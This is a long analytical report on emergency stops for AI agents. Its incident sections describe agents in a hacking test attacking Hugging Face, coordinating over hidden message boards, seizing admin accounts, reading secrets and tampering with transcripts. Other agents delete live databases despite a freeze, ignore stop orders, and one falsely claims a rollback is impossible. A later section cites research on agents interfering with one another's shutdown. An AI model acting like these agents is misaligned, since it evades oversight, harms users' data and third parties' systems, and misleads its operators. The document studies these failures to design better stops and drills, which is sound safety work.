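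| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who did it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
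| 23 July | Staff report every job using the model family shut down |
| 29 July | Staff find one more copy of the model and shut it down |

**Detection** failed even though there were several alerts. The alert that led to a stop came nearly eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server, and it concerned different activity, inside OpenAI. In the meantime, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

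The decision went wrong earlier, on 27 June. The responders had already traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal server as a message board, so they had most of the information they needed. The advice not to stop looks poor in hindsight, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems, and an alert about probing may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI reports that when the leaders responsible for incident response let the tests resume a week later, they did not know of the message board or did not grasp its significance.

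The first recovery was incomplete because it restored the server to an earlier state but left the model behind most of the activity unchanged. On 5 and 6 July, staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known flaws and started a clean copy. This would have been a respectable response to a conventional break-in, but the agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the new server started. That model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board existed, had found a new way to pass messages.

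On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. The delay let agents read 956 stored secrets by 14:43, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48, one agent created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to end the runs, an agent solved the problem it had been assigned.

The agents' access remained after their runs were ended. Responders deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began. They also disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents active on 19 July, which ran on a different model from the earlier agents, had regained administrator rights with material those agents had left behind. Stopping every agent on 13 July would still have left that material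 for the next batch.

### How many agents, and which ones to stop

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents in the group behaved. Two of the researchers work for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

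At a minute each, stopping 700 agents one by one would take almost 12 hours. Stopping the agent that acted as coordinator would not have been a shortcut, although it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed work on in turn, and the coordinator was itself the designated successor of the agent that had founded the board. Only nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

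OpenAI widened the stop in stages from 19 to 25 July, from the active runs to the whole test, then to every job using the model family, and then to models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found one more copy of the model, which handled little traffic. To stop a group of agents quickly, a company needs to know beforehand which runs share a model, a server or a credential. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the related point that testing agents individually can miss what they do together, though it offers no test results.

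Nobody at OpenAI seems to have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It faded after a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended, but the runs may have reached a limit on time or computing power. If so, that ordinary limit did more to contain the attack than any alert, though it took effect only after agents had gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

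The investigators also found that agents had successfully tampered with their own transcripts, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records.

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It used AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days people would have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack logs from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines and advises others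 to have one ready before an incident.

It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread over a weekend. Much of the trouble at OpenAI also came at weekends. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the one on 19 July came at 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. Four dates are weak evidence, and long unattended runs may be more common at weekends. Low staffing would explain some of the delay, but OpenAI has not said who was on duty.

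In August, OpenAI promised to set triggers for escalating such alerts and to clarify who may pause or end a run. The September run, in which there was confusion about who had that authority, came 25 days after the report, so the new rules may not have been in force yet.

### Replit: a rollback that worked after all

OpenAI's cases come from research, while the next three involve people using agents for ordinary work. Those three are much less well documented because the main evidence is the users' own posts.

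In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service in which an AI agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account, the agent then ran a database command that deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

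Lemkin discovered the loss too late to stop it, though it is unclear how long the discovery took. The freeze was a stop order given in advance, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and Lemkin complained that the service offered no way to enforce it.

The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand, or written new data over the old. An agent has no special knowledge of the backup system unless it has a tool that can query it, and its statement that the data had gone was a guess. Its explanation that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated, was also a guess. The agent produced that explanation on request after the event, and it does not establish why the agent ran the command.

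Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones, and that Replit was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures would enforce the freeze that Lemkin could only request. Masad also pointed out that Replit already had a one-click restore, so recovery had been possible throughout, though neither the agent nor, at first, Lemkin knew it.

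### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. A single request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted both the storage volume and its backups.

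No person can detect a fault, decide to stop the agent and deliver the stop in nine seconds. Even if someone had pressed a button immediately, a stop that took 35 seconds to work would have taken effect 26 seconds too late. Only a control that acted before the commit point could have helped, either a key without permission to delete volumes or a confirmation that the agent could not give itself.

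The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. Rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, so PocketOS helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than a day after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data a few days after the loss, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the company had changed the interface to delay such deletions.

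A delay like this postpones the commit point, after which an action can't be undone. If a host keeps deleted data for 24 hours, the owner has a day to notice and cancel the deletion, however fast the agent acted. The delay uses some storage and would inconvenience only someone who needed the data gone immediately.

Crane's account is that of an angry customer who blamed both Cursor and Railway. He gave the nine-second figure, and it is unclear whether it covers only the deletion or also the agent's steps before it.

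### OpenClaw: stopping an agent by phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her e-mail. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat applications. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox, but on her real one the agent started clearing messages without asking.

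Detection and decision went well. Yue was watching, understood at once what was wrong and typed several orders to stop, but the agent carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini in her home where the agent was running and ended its processes there. How long this took is unknown. By its own count, the agent had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. Mail services commonly keep such messages for a while, so many were probably recoverable, but it is unclear whether she got them all back.

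Yue believes that the large mailbox filled the model's available memory and that the harness dropped her instruction when it shortened the conversation. This is a plausible explanation for the missing approvals, but it doesn't explain the ignored stop orders, which were new messages. They may have been waiting for a running step to finish, or the model may have read them and continued. When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the model replied that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had restated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show whether the model had remembered it.

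She needed a stop that bypassed the conversation and worked from where she was. Ending the processes was reliable, but she had to be at the keyboard to do it. She could also have revoked the agent's mailbox access from a phone, through her e-mail account, if she had thought of it while watching her messages disappear.

### Which part failed

| Case | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Reach | Recovery |
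|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Worked, within 15 minutes | Failed: staff unsure | Failed: no automatic stop | Run ended by hand | New controls; model abandoned |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Failed: days late | Failed on 27 June | Slow: over 5 hours from alert | Failed: accounts and a model copy remained | First attempt failed |
| Replit, July 2025 | Too late | No chance to decide | Failed: the freeze was only text | No separation from live data | Worked, against the agent's advice |
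| PocketOS, April 2026 | Too late | No chance to decide | No stop could arrive in time | Backups stored with the data | Slow, and dependent on the host |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Worked, at once | Worked, at once | Failed by phone, worked at the machine | Agent's processes ended | Unclear |

"Reach" here means whether the stop, or a limit set beforehand, covered everything the agent could use. The entries for the OpenAI cases are based on a company's review of its own conduct, and those for the other three are based mainly on users' posts. All of them are therefore less certain than they look in a table.

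Better monitoring would have helped most in the Hugging Face case and almost not at all in the OpenClaw case, where the user was already monitoring the agent. Faster delivery of the stop command would have saved some of Yue's e-mail but none of Crane's data. In the three deployment cases, a gate outside the conversation that held deletions until a person approved them would have guarded against all the damage. It would have been less dependable against the agents of July 2026, which gained administrator rights over the systems around them and might have gained access to the gate as well.

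Two of the failures had the same cause, though they occurred in different products. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's approval rule were both instructions that a model had to retain and follow. Each seemed to work until the agent broke it, so neither user had much warning that the rule was weaker than a setting.

### What five published failures cannot show

Like the public bug reports about stop controls, these cases show that failures happen but not how often, because people rarely report a stop that works.

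The distortion can be enormous. Let *f* be the share of stops that fail, *a* the chance that a failed stop becomes public and *b* the chance that a successful one does. The share of failures among the published cases is

*af* / (*af* + *b*(1 − *f*)).

Suppose that 1 percent of stops fail, and that one in 20 failures becomes public but only one in 10,000 successes does. Out of 10,000 stops, 100 would fail. Five of those failures and about one success would become public. Someone who read all six accounts would conclude that stops fail more than 80 percent of the time.

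The failures that become public are not typical either. Lemkin and Yue had large audiences, and Yue's job made her story especially newsworthy. Two of the five cases come from OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that its controls are worse than other companies', because OpenAI also published timelines that most companies would keep private. A company whose agents did the same damage but whose logs had expired would not appear among these cases.

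The five incidents also include no false stops, in which someone halted a healthy agent and lost a day's work. Such cases must exist, but they are rarely embarrassing enough to make the news. Without them, the collection always seems to support stopping sooner, and it cannot show when doing so would do more harm than good. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have correctly dismissed many similar alerts. If OpenAI published how many, readers could judge whether the staff's advice was careless or was reasonable but turned out badly.

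Companies can collect the missing cases by recording every stop order, including routine ones, along with the times of the agent's first wrong action, the alert, the order and the last effect of the agent's actions. They could then calculate how often stops fail and how long an ordinary stop takes.

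## Emergency stops in older automated systems

Trading systems, oil wells and large computer networks needed emergency stops long before AI agents existed, and investigators have explained in detail why some of those stops failed. In the four cases in this section, the stop, the rollback or the repair tools made the original fault worse or failed to contain it. An AI agent's controls could fail in the same ways.

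### Knight Capital: a rollback before the diagnosis

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router received 212 small customer orders and turned them into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

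The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would send orders without limit if anything activated it.

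In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme to replace the old Power Peg code. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg.

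Knight's systems had produced warnings. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of them sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alerts and could not block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router.

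Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

| | Seven correct servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollback | The flag starts the new code, which handles orders correctly | The flag starts Power Peg, which sends orders without limit |
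| After the rollback | The flag starts Power Peg | The flag starts Power Peg |

The technicians presumably suspected the newest change, which is often a good guess. But they restored only the software, while incoming orders still carried the flag, and the old version had been harmless only because nobody was setting the flag any more. If orders were spread evenly over the servers, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

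The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose a company runs eight copies of an agent that closes customer accounts. It changes its customer database to write the day before the month, but updates the instructions for only seven copies. The eighth misreads the dates and closes active accounts. Staff see that the trouble began after the update, so they restore the old instructions everywhere, and now all eight copies misread the dates. Restoring old instructions is safe only if the data, tools and permissions they relied on are unchanged or are restored too.

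Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, and given the technicians time to compare the eight servers. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. As part of the settlement, Knight agreed to have an independent consultant review its incident procedures and the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders. Such a link checks the limit before each order goes out. The same check suits AI agents well, because a spending limit can block the next payment even if nobody yet knows what is wrong.

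The order also criticises how Knight had handled earlier errors. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A company whose agent has made wrong refunds could make the same mistake by adding a check on refunds but not on payments.

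### Deepwater Horizon: hidden faults in the backup

Knight had no stop for its router, but the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had several for its well. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and seals on the seabed. Its blind shear ram, a pair of blades, was meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reconstructs the events of that evening.

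| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:51 | Oil and gas start to enter the well, according to a computer simulation |
| 9:31 | The driller notices an abnormal pressure difference |
| About 9:43 | The crew closes a rubber seal around the pipe, but it leaks |
| About 9:47 | The crew closes at least one stronger seal, which holds |
| About 9:49 | The first explosions occur, fuelled by gas that had already passed the seals |
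| 9:52 to 9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no sign that it works |

The emergency disconnect should have closed the shear ram and then released the rig so that it could move away. Someone pressed the button three to seven minutes after the first explosions. The uncertainty over authority mentioned earlier contributed to this delay. By then, the explosions had probably cut the cables that carried the button's signal down from the rig. If someone had pressed the button before 9:49, the cables would still have worked, but it is uncertain whether the ram would have sealed the well.

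Experts have also disagreed about whether the disconnect sequence began. According to Bud's Offshore Energy's *more on the deepwater horizon bop failure* (2011), a forensic report by the certification company DNV found that it never started. The blog's author thinks investigators may have too quickly dismissed the possibility that the sequence started and then aborted when the ram failed to close fully.

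The rig had an automatic backup for this situation, a deadman system. It was designed to fire the shear ram if the preventer lost all three of the following: power and communication from the rig, hydraulic pressure from the rig, and contact between its two control units, the blue and yellow pods. Either pod could fire the ram alone. The explosions probably caused all three losses, but investigators found faults throughout the system.

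| Part | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pod | Bad wiring had drained its main battery | The pod was dead |
| Valve in the yellow pod | Its two coils worked against each other because of bad wiring | With both coils powered, the valve would have stayed shut |
| Small battery in the yellow pod | It had probably run down | One coil had no power, so the other could open the valve |
| Shear ram | The drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre | The blades closed only partly and did not seal the well |

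The yellow pod worked only because one fault cancelled another. The crew's earlier emergency stop sealed the well at 9:47, but it probably also buckled the pipe and so disabled the backup stop. Sealing the well created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the most likely cause of the bend. The board could not rule out that the weight of the equipment above had bent the pipe instead.

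Every week, the rig's operators inspected and tested only the parts of the preventer that they needed for daily drilling. Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required tests of the deadman system. A simple test could have missed the faults anyway. Either pod can fire the ram, so a test that only checks whether the ram closes will pass with one pod dead. Testing the coils one at a time would not have revealed the bad wiring either, since each coil could open the valve alone. For all the drilling before the day of the accident, the rig had also used pipe wider than the ram's published cutting capacity.

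After the accident, new rules required function tests of deadman systems, but the board found that these tests could still miss the same wiring faults. *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that a federal panel also recommended research into whether a preventer can cut pipe while a well is flowing.

The cut cables are a reason to give agents a stop that needs no message. A gate could allow an agent's actions only while it receives a fresh permission every 30 seconds. If the connection to the operators failed, the agent would lose its permission within half a minute. This has the same drawback as short-lived access tokens.

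The two pods show why a company should test each of its stops separately. If staff close the gate and revoke the agent's credentials at the same moment in a drill, the agent may stop even though one of the two controls has been broken for months. Staff should also test the controls in the order they expect to use them, because one can block the next. For example, cutting the network can block an order to end the agent's process.

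### Cloudflare: a kill switch that caused an outage

A stop can also work as ordered and still break something else. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had a 25-minute outage that affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to the use of an internal kill switch.

That morning, Cloudflare engineers were changing the company's firewall to protect websites from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular software library for building web pages. While releasing the change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers, so they turned it off with a kill switch that sends commands to every server within seconds. The failure that followed had four steps.

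1. The firewall applies a list of rules to each request. Most rules block, log or skip a request, but an "execute" rule runs a second list of rules. The testing tool depended on an execute rule.
2. The kill switch told the servers to skip this rule, and they did.
3. Another piece of code then collected the results. It assumed that every execute rule had produced one, looked for a result that did not exist, and failed.
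4. The server returned an error in place of the website.

The bug had been in the code for years. Staff had used the kill switch successfully several times, and they followed the written procedure this time too, but they had never used the switch on an execute rule. The earlier successes were good evidence that it could disable other kinds of rule, but almost no evidence that it could disable execute rules.

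An agent's harness could contain the same kind of bug. Suppose staff have used a gate to refuse hundreds of account closures without trouble. The first time they use it to refuse a payment, the harness looks for a payment reference in the reply, finds none and crashes. If that harness runs 200 agents, they all crash, and staff may lose the record of what each was doing. To prevent this, a company has to test the stop on every type of action the agent can take, including rare ones.

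Nothing harmful was happening when Cloudflare's staff used the switch, so they could have disabled the tool slowly. If 1 percent of the servers had received the order first, and the affected traffic was spread evenly, only about 0.3 percent of traffic would have failed. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

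Staged release can add only a short delay to an emergency stop, though any delay seems to conflict with the stop's purpose. A company with 200 agents could apply an untried stop to one of them, wait 20 seconds to see that nothing else breaks, and then apply it to the rest. A faulty agent that makes 12 writes a minute would make four more in that time. This delay is reasonable for a stop that staff have never used on that kind of action. If they have already tested it, or if the agents are making large payments, they should stop all the agents at once.

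In Cloudflare's outage, automated alerts arrived three minutes after the change, but staff took another 21 minutes to reverse it. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, explains that Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal tools had failed along with the services they depended on. The company has since created backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services.

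Cloudflare has also changed how its servers handle a configuration they cannot read. A server now keeps the last good version where possible. Where none exists, Cloudflare decides case by case whether to fail open or closed. Keeping the last good version would also suit a gate for agents. If the latest list of stopped agents arrives damaged, the gate should keep using the previous list, so that an agent staff have already halted stays halted.

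Repairs to a safety system can also fail. Cloudflare caused another outage on 20 February 2026 when it tried to automate a risky manual process as part of the same repair programme.

None of this means a company is better off without a kill switch. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches, arguing that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and that operators then need as many ways as possible to change it while it runs.

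### Facebook: an outage that disabled the repair tools

Unlike Cloudflare's staff, who were slow to reach their tools, Facebook's staff lost theirs altogether on 4 October 2021, when the company disconnected all its data centres from one another and from the internet. According to the company's engineering account (Facebook, 2021), a routine maintenance command was meant to assess the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links the data centres, but took down every link instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

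An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook had designed its DNS servers, which list its internet addresses, to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres. This makes sense when one location has a fault, because the others can take over. With the backbone down, no location could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew, although the DNS servers were still working. A rule that pauses each agent when it loses contact with its monitor has the same weakness, since a fault in the monitor pauses them all.

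Facebook's engineers now had no network route to the data centres, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. The company's separate management network for such emergencies was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, which Facebook had made hard to enter, and work on equipment it had made hard to modify. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by a manager at Facebook's parent company, Meta. Facebook still considers the strict security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

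The company promised more testing and said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of its backbone, but it did not announce a specific redesign. Its regular drills had taken whole data centres and regions offline, but never the backbone that connected them. Even so, the drills helped with the restart. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres. Switching everything on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes, so engineers increased the load gradually.

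AI agents have almost the same problem with shared dependencies. To stop an agent, an engineer may need the company's login system, its password store, its paging service, a dashboard and the network. If the agent manages staff accounts and disables them by mistake, the engineer may be unable to log in and stop it. A company can list everything its stop needs and check whether the agent could damage any of it. For each item the agent could damage, staff need a way to stop the agent without that item. They have to test this backup with the normal method switched off, because a backup that is separate in name can still fail in the same outage, as Facebook's emergency network did.

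A second route has its own risk, because emergency credentials are useful to an attacker or an agent trying to get around its limits. OpenAI's agents read many stored secrets in July 2026, so a company should keep emergency credentials where no agent can reach them, even if staff need a few more minutes to fetch them.

If 200 paused agents all resume at once and resend their unfinished requests, they can overload the database or the gate that has just recovered. Releasing them ten at a time avoids this and gives staff a chance to catch an agent that is still faulty before the others start.

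### Differences from agents

These four cases cannot show how a stop performs against a system that works around it, because none of the four systems chose new actions to reach a goal. Power Peg, for example, kept sending the same kind of order. An agent may look for a way around a control, as a new OpenAI model did in July 2026 when it found another way to pass messages. A successful test of an agent's stop also goes out of date faster, because the agent or its tools may have changed since the test.

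These older failures are still relevant because none of them depended on a system resisting shutdown. Knight's technicians would have made the same mistake with an obedient agent, and a dead battery disables an emergency stop on any system. An agent that resists adds to these problems.

The evidence on the older failures is also better, though its quality varies. Investigators recovered the blowout preventer from the seabed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used court-ordered tests of it and ran its own tests on similar valves. The board's report appeared four years after the accident and still had gaps, partly because the rig's owner, Transocean, disputed the board's authority and did not fully answer its demands for documents and interviews. The SEC's order also rests on a government investigation. The Cloudflare and Facebook accounts are more like OpenAI's reports on its agents, because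 each company examined its own failure and chose what to publish. Facebook declined to add anything about the bug in its audit tool when Communications of the ACM asked.

Emergency stops for AI agents are much easier to test under realistic conditions than those in older systems. An oil company cannot let a well blow out to see whether the ram will cut the pipe, but a software company can run 200 agents on a copy of its database, take down the login system, and find out whether the engineer on duty can still stop the agents.

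## Drills, failure rates and official requirements

Unlike a broken payroll program, which staff discover on payday, a broken emergency stop goes unnoticed until someone needs it. Engineers call this a hidden fault. Suppose an administrator changes a database password in March and forgets that the stop uses it too. If the first emergency comes in November, the company will have relied for eight months on a stop that could not work.

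An agent's stop can develop a hidden fault when, for example, a certificate expires, a developer adds a tool that bypasses the gate, or the only engineer with permission to trigger the stop leaves the company. Daily work continues despite such faults, as drilling did on the Deepwater Horizon while one of the blowout preventer's pods had a dead battery. A proof test finds them by ordering a real stop and checking the result.

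### The average probability of failure on demand

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants estimate how likely a stop is to fail if someone needs it at a random moment. They call this the average probability of failure on demand. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of *λ* a year, and staff test the stop every *T* years and repair what they find. Right after a test, the stop works. The chance that it is broken then climbs steadily to about *λT* just before the next test, so the average is

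*λT* / 2.

If a stop develops 0.1 faults a year, or one every ten years, and staff test it yearly, the probability that it fails in an emergency is 0.05, or one in 20. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.004, or one in 240. Faults occur just as often, but staff find them sooner.

A second stop lowers the figure further. If the two stops break independently and staff test both on the same day, the average chance that both are broken is

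(*λT*)² / 3,

or about 0.003 with yearly tests. Squaring 0.05 would give 0.0025, which is too low because both stops are most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the year.

Some faults break both stops at once. For example, a gate and a tool for revoking passwords may both need the company's login system. If a share *β* of each stop's faults also affects the other, the average becomes

((1 − *β*)*λT*)² / 3 + *βλT* / 2.

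With yearly tests and 10 percent of faults shared, the risk is 0.0027 + 0.005, or about 0.008. The shared faults account for almost two-thirds of it.

| Test interval | One stop | Two independent stops | Two stops, 10% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Quarterly | 0.013 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Monthly | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

Staff can lower the average chance that both stops fail, without extra tests, by checking one stop in January and the other in July instead of both at once. If 10 percent of faults are shared, the average falls from 0.008 to about 0.004, provided that staff who find a fault in one stop look for the same cause in the other.

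The formulas assume that *λT* is small, that repairs are immediate and that a test finds every fault. The last assumption is often wrong. If a test finds only a share *c* of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone rebuilds the stop after *L* years, the average for a single stop is

*cλT* / 2 + (1 − *c*)*λL* / 2.

If monthly tests find 80 percent of faults and the stop is rebuilt every three years, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.033, eight times what it would be if the tests found every fault. Testing weekly would only lower it to 0.031, so the company should make the test more thorough instead.

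### Why agents strain the formulas

Software mostly breaks when someone changes it, rather than running down with time like a battery. Suppose a company changes its agents' model, tools or harness once a week. If each change has a 0.2 percent chance of breaking the stop, the stop will break about once every ten years. At 2 percent, it will break about once a year, and if the company tests it only yearly, it will be broken 37 percent of the time on average. Testing after every change is therefore better than testing on fixed dates.

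The formulas also assume that emergencies come at random, regardless of whether the stop works. An agent that finds a way around its gate creates the fault and the emergency together. If this happens in a share *a* of emergencies, the chance of failure is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*λT* / 2.

Even if *a* is only 2 percent, monthly tests give 0.024 instead of 0.004. More frequent tests of the same kind barely help, because the fault does not exist until the agent creates it. An agent that steals an administrator's password may defeat both stops, so *β* could be much higher than 10 percent.

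Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study of 17 models by Amelie Knecht and three colleagues. An agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. These controlled experiments do not give a rate for real companies, but they are a reason to distrust a drill that uses one cooperative agent.

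The formulas are still useful for comparing test schedules, but a company that wants to claim a failure rate needs trials. If a stop works in all twelve monthly drills, its failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure. A software company could run that many overnight, but repeating one easy case 299 times would show almost nothing about how often the stop fails in hard cases.

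### A stand-down drill for a group of agents

A November 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. It recommends that organisations run the drill with agents working as a team and give agents no system access until they pass.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Gleb Tsipursky proposes a drill for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent notice to a supplier. Halfway through, staff withdraw the agent's permission. They then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

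The same procedure would suit a company with 20 account-closing agents. Staff run the agents on a copy of the customer database and queue ten closures. They schedule a customer notice, let one agent start a child agent, and leave a script running in the background. Two of the agents use a different database key from the rest. Then, without warning the engineer on duty, staff make one agent close the wrong accounts, and she orders all 20 to stop.

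| What must cease | How staff check | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Read the inference engine's log | Any run receives an answer |
| Queued closures | Read the database's own log | Any closure commits after the company's time limit |
| The scheduled notice | Watch a test mail server past the scheduled time | The notice arrives |
| Child agents and scripts | Compare running processes with a list made beforehand | Any process is still running |
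| Access | Try every key, token and open session | Any request succeeds |
| Messages between agents | Watch the shared storage | A new message or file appears |

Staff have to try the keys themselves because an idle agent looks the same as one that has lost access. They also have to watch for longer than the longest delay in the system. If a script runs every night, watching for ten minutes won't show whether it has been stopped. A separate run without a stop order should confirm that the queued closures and the notice go through, because if they would have failed anyway, their absence during the drill doesn't show that the stop worked.

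The drill should record the times of the first wrong closure, the alert, the stop order and the last effect, using the receiving systems' clocks. The time limit for stopping depends on how much damage the company can accept. If it can repair 30 wrong closures, one agent making 12 a minute has to stop within two and a half minutes. If all 20 agents go wrong at once, they make 240 a minute, and the limit is seven and a half seconds. No person can stop them that quickly, so a company whose agents could all fail together needs an automatic stop or a lower speed limit.

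Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar standard for military systems. People must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires, and independent records must confirm that they have. The article also reports that on 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. The institute found no resulting harm, but an hour would be far too long for an agent that makes payments.

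Participants should agree on the success criteria before the drill. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, which is about cybersecurity exercises in general, points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. In its example, an analyst detects stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The article recommends recording how long each decision takes and naming a person responsible for each correction. Staff then need to repeat the drill to check that the correction worked.

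The most serious failure is a screen that shows "stopped" while an agent is still acting, because staff will start the repair too early. A slow stop that reports its progress correctly is less dangerous.

### Drills with broken parts

An ordinary drill shows only that an emergency stop works under normal conditions. Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. Staff could use fault injection to test an emergency stop.

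| Fault | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Shut down the gate | Consequential actions are blocked |
| Flood the queue that carries stop orders | The order still arrives within the time limit |
| Take down the login system | The engineer stops the agents by a second route |
| Disconnect five of the 20 agents | The screen lists five unconfirmed stops, and their permissions expire |
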